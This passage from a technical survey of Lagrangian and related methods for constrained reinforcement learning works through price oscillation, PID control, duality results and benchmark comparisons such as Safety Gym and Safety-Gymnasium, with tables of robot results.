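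$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J-\lambda\nabla_\theta D\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(D-d_0)\big)$$

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda d$. It doesn't require a search over actions or a separate limit for each state.

The convergence proofs require the price to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has almost settled before the price changes much. The critic must change faster than both. Chow and colleagues set out these three time scales in an appendix. Each step size must shrink, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, and the ratio of a slower step size to a faster one must tend to zero. For example, at update $k$ the policy's step size could be $1/k^{0.6}$ and the price's $1/k$. After 10,000 updates, the price's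 step size would be a fortieth of the policy's.

### A run in which the price overshoots

Suppose the highest return a robot can earn with an expected safety cost of $D$ is $10D-D^2/2$, and the budget is 5. At price $\lambda$, the best policy has cost $10-\lambda$, so the correct price is 5 and the best return within the budget is 37.5. Training is gradual, so in each round the policy's cost moves only halfway to $10-\lambda$. The price changes by half the cost's excess over the budget. Both updates use the values from the round before.

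| Round | Price | Safety cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.8 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 24.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.4 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 41.6 |

The price is already correct in round 2, but the policy has barely responded, so the price keeps rising. It peaks at 7.8, when the cost finally falls to the budget. The policy then becomes too cautious and loses a third of the attainable return. This caution brings the price down too far, and the policy is over budget again from round 11.

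Cutting the price's step size to a tenth stops the cost from swinging, but the cost then stays more than 0.5 above the budget for over 40 rounds. Starting at the correct price of 5 doesn't solve the problem either. The first policy still has a cost of 10, so the price climbs to 8.75 and the cost later drops to 2.2.

Chow and colleagues object that although the method's objective always encourages safety, the price may at times be too low to produce a safe policy. They also found the results sensitive to the initial price. Setting it too high made the updates overly conservative, and setting it too low led to more violations. They chose the initial price by grid search, which is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each value tried would require another training run with its own collisions.

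### The price as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual price is proportional to the sum of all past excesses, which makes it an integral controller. Such controllers tend to oscillate, with the price a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as in the table. A PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term:

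$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\,D-D_{\text{prev}})\big)$$

Here $\Delta=D-d_0$ is the current excess and $I$ is the running sum of excesses, which the algorithm keeps from falling below zero. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term raises the Lagrange multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the budget. With $K_P=K_D=0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

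The example above uses $K_I=0.5$. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=0.5$ raises the price to 5 after one round instead of two. The cost then falls no lower than 3.75 and later exceeds the budget by only 0.3 instead of 0.9.

Stooke and colleagues explain the improvement with an equation of motion. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters and $g(x)$ the excess over the budget. If both updates run continuously, with $\alpha$ the price's learning rate, then

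$$\ddot x+\big(A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top\big)\dot x+\alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g=0$$

This describes an oscillator in which the matrix $A$ acts as friction. $A$ depends on the curvature of the return and of the safety cost. The proportional term, with strength $\beta$, adds friction in the direction in which the safety cost changes.

They tested the controller with PPO in Safety Gym. Proportional control damped the oscillations while keeping the return high. In the ordinary method, a larger $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but the price then jumped between extremes and the return fell. On all four tasks in the comparison, proportional control reduced total violations during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1. On a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

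Two further changes make the method easier to tune. When the price $\lambda$ is high, $r-\lambda d$ can produce very large updates, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$. At a price of 9, the reward then has a weight of 10% and safety cost 90%. They also scale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, because multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the correct price by ten, and a controller tuned for the old rewards then reacts too slowly. This scaling made learning almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

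*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after a lot of tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID control had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded was higher, 83 against 64. The controller responds only to the average cost, so it does not specifically prevent a few very bad runs.

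### One critic for reward and price

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduces RCPO, which trains a single critic on the penalised reward $r-\lambda d$, where $\lambda$ weights the safety penalty $d$. This weight depends on the measured constraint, which doesn't have to be a discounted sum. It can be an average torque or the probability of a crash, for which there is no Bellman equation. The discounted penalty in the critic only guides the policy towards safety.

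RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies it. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a torque limit. Using no torque minimises the penalty and meets the limit, so this convergence result applies if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any starting point. However, a policy that meets the limit may still perform the task poorly.

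A single critic also has to relearn its estimates whenever the weight on safety cost changes. Stooke and colleagues therefore use separate critics for return and safety cost, so the algorithm can combine their estimates with any weight.

Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with PPO and limited their average torque to 25%. The table compares RCPO with no penalty and with a fixed price of 0.1, giving the return and, in brackets, the torque:

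| Robot | No penalty | Fixed price of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 72.7 (24.0%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364.1 (24.6%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,610.7 (31.5%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 1,138.5 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 1,151.8 (28.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | 1,547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313.1 (36.7%) | 1,012.2 (16.6%) | 1,031.5 (15.2%) |

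No fixed penalty weight suits every robot. A weight of 0.1 works well for Ant, but it stops HalfCheetah from running and is too low to bring Swimmer within the limit. RCPO found a usable weight for most robots, although three of them ended slightly over the 25% limit. It clearly failed on Walker2d, which was already within the limit without any penalty and earned almost six times as much reward that way as with RCPO.

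### What the duality theorem implies

The Lagrangian method looks for the best policy at each value of the multiplier and then for the right multiplier. This reverses the order of optimization in the original saddle-point problem, which in general can change the optimal value. The difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs, including those with continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly within the budget.

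Take the choice between the hall (a return of 0.9 and one collision) and the corridor (0.6 and none), with a budget of 0.2. At price $\lambda$, the value of the best policy is

$$\max(0.9-\lambda,\;0.6)+0.2\,\lambda$$

This is lowest at $\lambda=0.3$, where it equals 0.66. Taking the hall on one trip in five also earns 0.66, so there is no gap.

The proof uses the fact that for any two policies, there is a third whose visits to states and actions are a weighted average of theirs, with return and safety cost averaged in the same proportions. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the safety budget. If some policy has a safety cost strictly below the budget, this concavity is enough to make the duality gap zero, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy.

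*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem seems fundamentally no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from finding the price. But the right price does not determine the mix of actions, as in the earlier three-action example. At a price of 0.3, the hall and the corridor score the same, and any slightly different price favours one of them. An algorithm could switch between them forever, with the correct average over all its policies but no single policy that uses the budget well.

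Neural networks add another gap. Suppose that, for every policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\omega$ in any state, summed over all actions. Paternain and colleagues prove that the dual problem for the network has a value of at least

$$J^*-\big(B_r+\lambda^*B_d\big)\frac{\omega}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J^*$ is the best return within the budget, $B_r$ and $B_d$ are the largest reward and safety cost of a single step, and $\lambda^*$ is the best price for a slightly tighter budget. With a flexible enough network, $\omega$ is tiny. A Gaussian policy is not that flexible. If the best mix is a left turn with probability 1/6 and a right turn with probability 5/6, a narrow Gaussian that always turns right differs from it by 1/3. With $B_r=B_d=\lambda^*=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound then permits a loss of 67 when no policy can earn more than 100.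 Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the usual networks, which output a mean and sometimes a variance, are not universal approximators of distributions.

The bound also applies to the value of the dual problem, not to the safety of the final policy. Their convergence theorem assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy for every weight on the safety cost, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. In their test, an agent on a grid had to cross a river by a safe or an unsafe bridge. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each weight, but closed more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step instead.

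### Convergence with continuous actions

For neural policies with continuous actions, the available guarantees are local. In *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Liu and Lin (2023) find that several earlier proofs cover only the average over all policies or a mixture of them, so they would hold even if the algorithm kept oscillating around the limit.

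The actor-critic method SLDAC converges with probability one to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. At a KKT point, to first order, no small change in the policy's parameters can raise the return without breaking a limit. The theorem covers Gaussian policies with a neural network for the mean and the variance, and it holds even when the algorithm reuses old data and updates the critics only once per step. However, SLDAC has to start from a safe policy, and the KKT point it reaches may be far from the best policy.

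SLDAC repeatedly replaces the return and the safety costs with convex approximations and solves the simpler problem, rather than adjusting a Lagrange multiplier in small steps. So it is also not a Lagrangian method in the sense used here. It is closer to CPO, which also solves an approximate constrained problem at each update.

### Prices based on stored data

SAC-Lagrangian, or SAC-Lag, combines a price with an off-policy method. For states from the replay buffer, the actor minimises

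$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{buffer},\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_d(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is SAC's bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$. SAC trains two return critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimating returns. In the basic version that *SGPC* describes, the price on safety cost also depends on the safety critic and rises when the average $Q_d$ over the sampled states is above the budget.

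That average can be wrong even if the critic is accurate. As with SDDPG, the stored states come from earlier policies, and Chow and colleagues blame this for the weaker safety of their off-policy algorithms. The states also come from all stages of a run. If a run has a total cost of 40, spread evenly, and there is no discounting, the cost remaining from each state averages only 20. With a budget of 25, the price would fall even though the policy is well over the limit.

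A safety critic that underestimates the cost also keeps the penalty weight on that cost too low. In the on-policy methods described above, the weight at least depends on the cost measured in recent runs.

*SGPC* suggests another reason why off-policy training oscillates near the limit. The return critics have learned mostly from unsafe or borderline behaviour, so their estimates can be unreliable just when the policy enters the safe region.

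### Pricing the worst runs

A Lagrange multiplier based on average cost can also fall despite a disastrous run. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth costs 100. The average is 19, so with a budget of 25, an ordinary Lagrangian method would lower the multiplier. A method that used the average over the worst 10% of runs, which is 100, would raise it.

A distributional safety critic estimates the cost of the worst runs by learning the distribution of future cost. It outputs quantiles, such as the cost that only one run in ten exceeds. The training loss weights underestimates of this quantile nine times as heavily as overestimates, so the estimate settles where one outcome in ten is higher. Averaging the quantiles in the upper tail gives the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

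Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), introduced in 2021, replaces the expected cost with the CVaR. A 2023 version estimates the CVaR with a quantile critic of this kind and, according to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, also uses the critic's estimate to set the weight on safety cost. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low.

Safe Langevin soft actor-critic (SL-SAC), from 2026, uses the critic's CVaR to train the actor but sets the penalty on safety cost from the observed costs of its worst recent runs. It also trains several pairs of return critics and adds noise to their updates to keep them different from one another and away from poor solutions.

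Rare events are hard to estimate. If the quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $e$, the error in the CVaR over the worst fraction $q$ of runs is at most $e/\sqrt q$. With $e=5$ and $q=0.1$, the CVaR error can be almost 16, which is large compared with a budget of 25.

The researchers tested SL-SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, training five agents per method. The table gives the return on six of the tasks, with the safety cost in brackets. SAC-PID is SAC with a PID controller that sets the price on safety cost.

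| Task | SAC-Lag | SAC-PID | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 (13.7) | 1,823 (4.6) | 2,846 (10.6) | 3,104 (3.6) |
| Hopper | 935 (18.6) | 997 (48.5) | 1,040 (15.4) | 1,293 (12.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,142 (0.3) | 5,428 (0.2) | 2,995 (7.2) | 5,184 (0.0) |
| CarCircle | 19.6 (29.3) | 28.4 (11.3) | 17.0 (15.8) | 17.7 (8.9) |
| CarGoal | 11.9 (17.3) | 23.9 (21.5) | 10.3 (6.8) | 22.2 (10.1) |
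| PointGoal | 15.0 (20.0) | 14.9 (36.4) | 5.5 (3.2) | 11.0 (16.9) |

SL-SAC had the lowest cost on seven of the ten tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC at zero on HalfCheetah, and its average cost was within the limit on all ten. But the objective in a CMDP is to maximize return while keeping cost within the limit, so a cost far below the limit is no better than one just under it. Among the methods within the limit, SL-SAC had the highest return on only four tasks. On CarCircle, SAC-PID was also within the limit, and its return was 60% higher than SL-SAC's.

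In a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method ended above the limit, although SL-SAC's cost was lower than its competitors'.

### Nudging the actor towards safer actions

The SGPC method, also from 2026, adds a second source of pressure towards safety that does not disappear when the price falls. For each sampled state, the algorithm tries a few small random changes $\Delta a$ to the actor's action and picks the one that minimises

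$$\kappa\,\|\Delta a\|_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_d(s,a+\Delta a)-d_0\big)$$

The first term, with weight $\kappa$, favours small changes. The algorithm can also leave the action unchanged, and always does so if the action already looks safe. Otherwise, training pulls the actor towards the safer action. A separate multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It grows whenever the algorithm finds a correction and never shrinks, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

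SGPC resembles a safety layer, but it only changes the training. The robot still carries out the actor's own action, so a correction can't directly cause or prevent a collision.

The algorithm also adjusts for bias in the safety critic by subtracting the difference between the critic's average estimate and the average cost of recent runs. The researchers call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different lengths of time.

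They compared SGPC with five other off-policy methods on eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25. These are results for the versions built on SAC, averaged over 500 test runs:

| Task | SAC-Lag | SAC-PID | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 (22.1) | 1,618 (27.9) | 2,886 (7.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 (195.3) | 2,521 (3.0) | 2,658 (0.0) |
| Humanoid | 5,974 (0.5) | 5,697 (8.9) | 6,006 (0.0) |
| PointGoal | 20.6 (21.3) | 26.2 (26.5) | 25.6 (12.6) |
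| CarGoal | 34.8 (25.9) | 34.8 (23.1) | 31.8 (13.0) |
| PointButton | 32.6 (26.9) | 33.2 (22.0) | 29.4 (14.4) |

SAC-SGPC stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. On CarGoal and PointButton, its reward was about a tenth lower than that of SAC-PID, which also stayed within the limit. SAC-SGPC's average cost on CarGoal was 13.0 with a standard deviation of 18.5, so some runs must have gone well over the limit of 25.

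SAC-Lag's cost of 195 on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 389. One agent out of five ignoring the limit almost completely would produce these figures. In the SL-SAC comparison, SAC-Lag's cost on the same task was 7. The effectiveness of a penalty on safety cost can evidently vary widely between training runs, with some failing badly.

With a cost limit of 5, SAC-SGPC's cost was at most 1.8 on the four tasks tested, while SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on three of them. SAC-SGPC's advantage in return was less consistent. On PointGoal, its return was 18.7, while TD3 with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier reached 22.8 with a safety cost of 3.4.

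### Charging only for the excess

The ordinary price is the same for every unit of safety cost, whether it is the first of a run or the fiftieth. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, charge only for cost above the budget. If $C$ is the total safety cost of a run and $b$ the budget, their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-b)\big]\le0$$

For example, half of a policy's runs could have a safety cost of 20 and the other half 30. With a budget of 25, the policy exactly meets the CMDP's constraint on average cost, but its average excess is 2.5 because runs under budget don't offset runs over it.

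To apply such a limit, the policy needs the safety cost accumulated so far as an input. Like Ganguly and Ghosh, Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore include the remaining budget in the state. A distributional critic estimates the probability of exceeding the budget. During training, each run gets a random budget between 0 and 30, and a network learns how heavily to penalize safety cost for each budget, so the user can choose the budget after training.

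The excess is never negative, so under the usual rule the penalty weight could never fall. The algorithm therefore allows a small average excess and lowers the weight when the policy's average is below that amount.

On CarGoal, with a budget of 25, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared the full method, UCP, with simpler versions:

| Version | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
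|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP with one fixed budget in training | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| UCP with a limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on average cost, no record of past cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Penalizing only the safety cost above the budget cut the share of runs over budget from 36.4% to 9.4% and reduced the return by 2%. The average excess fell from 7.6 to 0.6. Training for one fixed budget almost eliminated violations, but it reduced the return further and required training a separate agent for each budget.

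Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that UCP matched or beat the competing methods on all six speed-limit tasks and clearly beat them on all 16 navigation tasks. For the speed-limit tasks, they picked the best of four budgets after training, which favours UCP.

The last row of the table suggests that much of the lead comes from something other than the new constraint. The version in that row is essentially an ordinary Lagrangian method with a distributional critic. On CarGoal, it met the CMDP's limit and had a higher return than UCP, and a far higher one than the 22.1 that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite as the best earlier model-free result. The new constraint made bad runs rarer on this task, but the high return probably came from the critic and the tuning.

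## Tests on simulated robots

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from simulated robots, which can break a safety limit without harming anyone. Achiam and colleagues found that their method, CPO, kept to the limit better than a Lagrangian method, and Chow and colleagues found the same for their own methods. But in a later comparison on harder tasks, Lagrangian methods kept to the limit much better than CPO.

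### CPO's first experiments

Achiam and colleagues designed two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle, but every step outside a narrow strip through the middle adds 1 to the safety cost. There are no walls, so only this cost keeps the agent inside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns 10 points for each apple it collects, and each bomb it picks up adds 1 to the safety cost.

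They trained a point mass with two action dimensions, the four-legged Ant with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. They tested every combination of agent and task except the humanoid on Gather:

| Task | Steps per run | Limit on safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50 to 65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 |

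These limits are strict. In Point-Circle, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the centre, so 89% of the circle's circumference lies outside the strip. In Point-Gather, there are eight bombs and only two apples, and the agent may pick up one bomb in every ten runs.

The main comparison was between CPO and a Lagrangian method with the same trust region and line search, so the two differed in how they set the weight on safety cost. Each method had five runs on the point-mass tasks and ten on the others.

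CPO approximately met the limit on all five tasks, and on the point-mass tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but strayed from it during training. On Ant-Circle, it roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, or 35 million steps, when the ant learned to run. The cost then rose sharply before the method could raise the penalty enough to control it.

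Starting with a high penalty coefficient did not solve this problem. On the point-mass tasks, an initial coefficient of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but greatly reduced its return. Achiam and colleagues also point out that the coefficient may fall before an agent learns a new, riskier skill.

A fixed penalty weight did no better on Ant-Circle. With a weight of 1, the ant accumulated a very large safety cost, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

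The published curves for every task except Point-Gather include the extra cost that CPO adds as a safety margin through cost shaping. Achiam and colleagues also measured the true cost with and without this margin. The margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it.

### The tests of the Lyapunov methods

Chow and colleagues reused three of these tasks in their 2020 paper and added HalfCheetah-Safe, in which the two-legged runner earns reward for running fast but has a speed limit. All four tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

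| Task | What costs 1 | Steps per run | Limit, DDPG versions | Limit, PPO versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Each step outside the strip | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Each bomb | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | Each bomb | Up to 500 | 10 | 5 |

If we ignore discounting, the limit on HalfCheetah-Safe lets the runner go too fast on a quarter of its steps.

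Chow and colleagues tested four versions each of DDPG and PPO: without a safety limit, with a Lagrange multiplier, with parameter projection and with action projection. They ran each version ten times on each task. The DDPG curves for HalfCheetah-Safe cover 50,000 episodes, or 10 million steps, and the PPO curves cover twice as many.

The projection methods quickly brought the safety cost below the limit and kept it there, while the unconstrained agents exceeded the limit. The Lagrangian agents' cost hovered around the limit. In many cases, action projection learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. Chow and colleagues take this as support for their view that action projection makes less conservative updates and gives smoother gradients.

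On HalfCheetah-Safe and the two gather tasks, the Lagrangian version of DDPG earned much less reward than at least one of the two projection methods. The Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded the limit during training on the same three tasks, but the projection methods did not.

The exception was Point-Circle, where the Lagrangian version of DDPG had a much higher return than the projection methods but broke the limit more often, so neither approach was clearly better. The Lagrangian version of PPO matched the projection methods in both return and safety.

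On the same three tasks, the DDPG versions tended to learn faster and the PPO versions kept to the limits better.

### Problems with the comparison

The difference in safety between DDPG and PPO is hard to interpret on the gather tasks because the PPO versions had limits half as high as the DDPG versions. Chow and colleagues may have chosen each limit based on what the algorithm could achieve, since their 2019 paper mentions that the PPO versions could satisfy lower limits. Of the three tasks on which they report the difference in safety, only HalfCheetah-Safe had the same limit for both algorithms.

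The limits on the gather tasks were also loose, at 20 to 50 times those that Achiam and colleagues used for the same agents. Ant-Gather has eight bombs, so if the agent can collect each bomb only once, the DDPG versions could never exceed their limit of 10.

The description of Point-Gather also appears to conflict with the plotted returns. According to Chow and colleagues, the agent loses 10 points for each bomb as well as incurring the safety cost. The two apples are worth 20 points, so an agent that averages more than two bombs must have a negative average return. Yet the Lagrangian PPO agent exceeded the limit of two bombs, and the axis for returns runs from 0 to 14. Perhaps the plotted returns leave out the penalty, or the agent exceeded the limit only briefly. If the penalty was part of the reward, even an agent with no safety limit had a strong reason to avoid bombs, which makes the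 task a weaker test of the constraint.

Chow and colleagues used SPPO in place of CPO in the comparison, to avoid the computing time of CPO's line search and to compare methods that all train by backpropagation. SPPO may be less safe than CPO because it lacks the line search's check on each update. The captions to the learning curves describe both projection versions of DDPG as safe during training, but only the action-projection version of PPO.

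For every algorithm, Chow and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and several other settings, and published the best result. They judged the settings by return and a "certain degree of constraint satisfaction", but gave no exact formula. All methods were treated the same way, but the results show how each performs after careful tuning, not on a first attempt. The search also included turning the safeguard on or off, so the results don't separate the effect of the projections from that of the recovery steps.

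Finally, the results are learning curves without a table of violations. A reader can see that one curve has fewer spikes than another but can't easily tell how many more unsafe steps one agent took than the other.

### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was meant to provide a standard way to measure such differences. Its 18 tasks with safety costs combine three robots, three goals and two levels of difficulty. The robots (Point, the two-wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) must reach a target, press the correct button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects, fixed pillars or moving obstacles. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot rely on memorising a safe path.

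Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step counted as 1 toward a limit of 25. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, and the Doggo robot for 100 million.

The tests measured return, excess cost and cost rate relative to unconstrained PPO. For example, if the cost limit is 25 and PPO has a cost of 75, PPO exceeds the limit by 50. A method with a cost of 35 exceeds it by 10, so its relative excess cost is 0.2. Return and excess cost describe the agent at the end of training, while the cost rate includes every unsafe step since the start.

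| Robots | Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| All | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| All | CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.014 | 0.274 |
| Point | CPO | 1.01 | 0.353 | 0.514 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.55 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed over 97% and had far fewer unsafe steps during training. CPO earned more reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it.

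They acknowledge that this contradicts the results of the original CPO paper, which also had Achiam as its first author. They attribute the difference to approximation errors, which they say kept CPO from fully meeting the limit on virtually all the tasks. They infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones.

One likely reason such errors do less harm to a Lagrangian method is that it adjusts its penalty weight according to the measured cost. Suppose CPO aims for a cost of 25 at every update, but its estimate is always 10 too low. Each new policy then has a cost of 35, however long training continues. A Lagrangian method with a cost of 35 would keep raising its penalty weight until the cost fell to 25.

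The test was not entirely fair to CPO either. Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, which had almost completely made up for CPO's errors in the original experiments. They also tuned the settings by hand and used only three runs per task. They warn that the results do not show each algorithm's best performance.

A low violation also does not mean that the Lagrangian methods solved the tasks. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was only 5% of unconstrained PPO's. Unconstrained PPO could control Doggo well, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

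Ray and colleagues did not test action projection, but they caution that such methods can be sensitive to how a robot's actions are scaled. A safety layer finds the nearest safe action, and which action is nearest depends on the units. If one unit of the left-wheel action produced twice as much speed as one unit of the right-wheel action, the layer would make a different correction than if both had the same effect.

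### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended these tests with more robots and with speed-limit tasks similar to HalfCheetah-Safe. They also published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and compared eight constrained methods that control a single robot. Their main table covers 20 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks. Counting the tasks on which each method's final average cost was within the limit gives these totals:

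| Method | Navigation tasks within limit | Median navigation return, relative to PPO | Speed tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 0.26 | 5 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 0.66 | 4 of 6 |
| PPO with a PID price | 9 of 20 | 0.12 | 6 of 6 |
| RCPO | 7 of 20 | 0.55 | 6 of 6 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 0.57 | 6 of 6 |
| PCPO | 9 of 20 | 0.25 | 6 of 6 |
| CUP | 11 of 20 | 0.25 | 6 of 6 |
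| FOCOPS | 7 of 20 | 0.30 | 5 of 6 |

(CUP, or constrained update projection, takes a step towards higher return and then projects the policy back towards the limit.)

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often on the navigation tasks but had a low return. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had about twice the return but met the limit on fewer than half of the tasks. The median return includes tasks on which a method broke the limit, so a high median does not necessarily come from safe policies. The large gap between the two Lagrangian methods also shows that the underlying algorithm matters as much as how the penalty weight is set.

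Meeting the limit was much easier on the speed tasks. Ji and colleagues' table shows four cases where a constrained method exceeded the limit, although they write that all of them met it. The largest excess was on Humanoid, where TRPO-Lagrangian's safety cost was 2.4 times the limit. Averaged over the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less safety cost than PPO and 45% less return. A method that does well on HalfCheetah-Safe may therefore fail at navigation, where the obstacles are in different places in each episode.

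Ji and colleagues also examined costs during training. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above the limit more often than CPO's, and also far below it more often. This supports the observation by Chow and colleagues that Lagrangian methods oscillate. CPO's cost stayed closer to the limit but still ended up slightly above it on several navigation tasks.

PID control reduced the oscillations and the time spent far above the limit, but this smoother training did not reliably lead to a safer final policy. The PID version of PPO had a final cost within the limit on fewer navigation tasks than the plain Lagrangian version did.

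The results also depend heavily on the code, and the gaps between implementations of the same method can be as large as many of the gaps between different methods. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the humanoid's speed task. All three met the limit, but their returns were 71%, 5% and 36% of PPO's. On a button-pressing task with the Car robot, the cost of FOCOPS was 1.2 times the limit in their implementation and six times the limit in the original.

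Even for algorithms without a safety limit, returns can vary widely between implementations. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares three implementations of PPO, including its own. On HalfCheetah, OmniSafe's version had an average return of 3,507, while the other two had 5,075 and 6,299. On Ant, OmniSafe's version had the highest return, 4,296, while the others had 1,781 and 2,607. A return given as a percentage of PPO's therefore depends on which implementation of PPO the researchers used.

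OmniSafe is a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, intended to let researchers run different methods in the same framework. It includes Lagrangian methods, methods that solve a constrained update (such as CPO and FOCOPS), and methods that add a fixed form of penalty. It also includes off-policy, model-based and offline methods. The published list omits both projection methods from Chow and colleagues, as do the main comparisons in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, although CPO is closely related to parameter projection.

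### Counting violations during training

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* notes that many benchmarks report only the return and cost of the final policy. These figures can hide a dangerous training process, which is why Ray and colleagues had recommended the cost rate. However, the cost rate does not show how often an agent breaks the cost limit. If the limit is 25, an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50, although the second breaks the limit in half of its episodes.

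Some recent studies therefore count how often the limit is broken and by how much. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a Lagrangian method based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The table gives results over the whole of PPO training on two tasks with the Car robot:

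| Task | Price update | Violation rate | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | Ordinary Lagrangian | 90% | 84.1 |
| CarButton | PID | 85% | 69.0 |
| CarButton | ADRC | 50% | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | Ordinary Lagrangian | 47% | 33.5 |
| CarCircle | PID | 53% | 31.2 |
| CarCircle | ADRC | 21% | 18.9 |

In the 2023 comparison, PPO-Lagrangian finished training on CarButton with a cost of about half the limit. The 2026 figures suggest that an agent trained this way could exceed the limit for most of its training before getting there, although the two studies used different code. ADRC did much better than the other ways of updating the Lagrange multiplier, but it still exceeded the limit half the time on CarButton.

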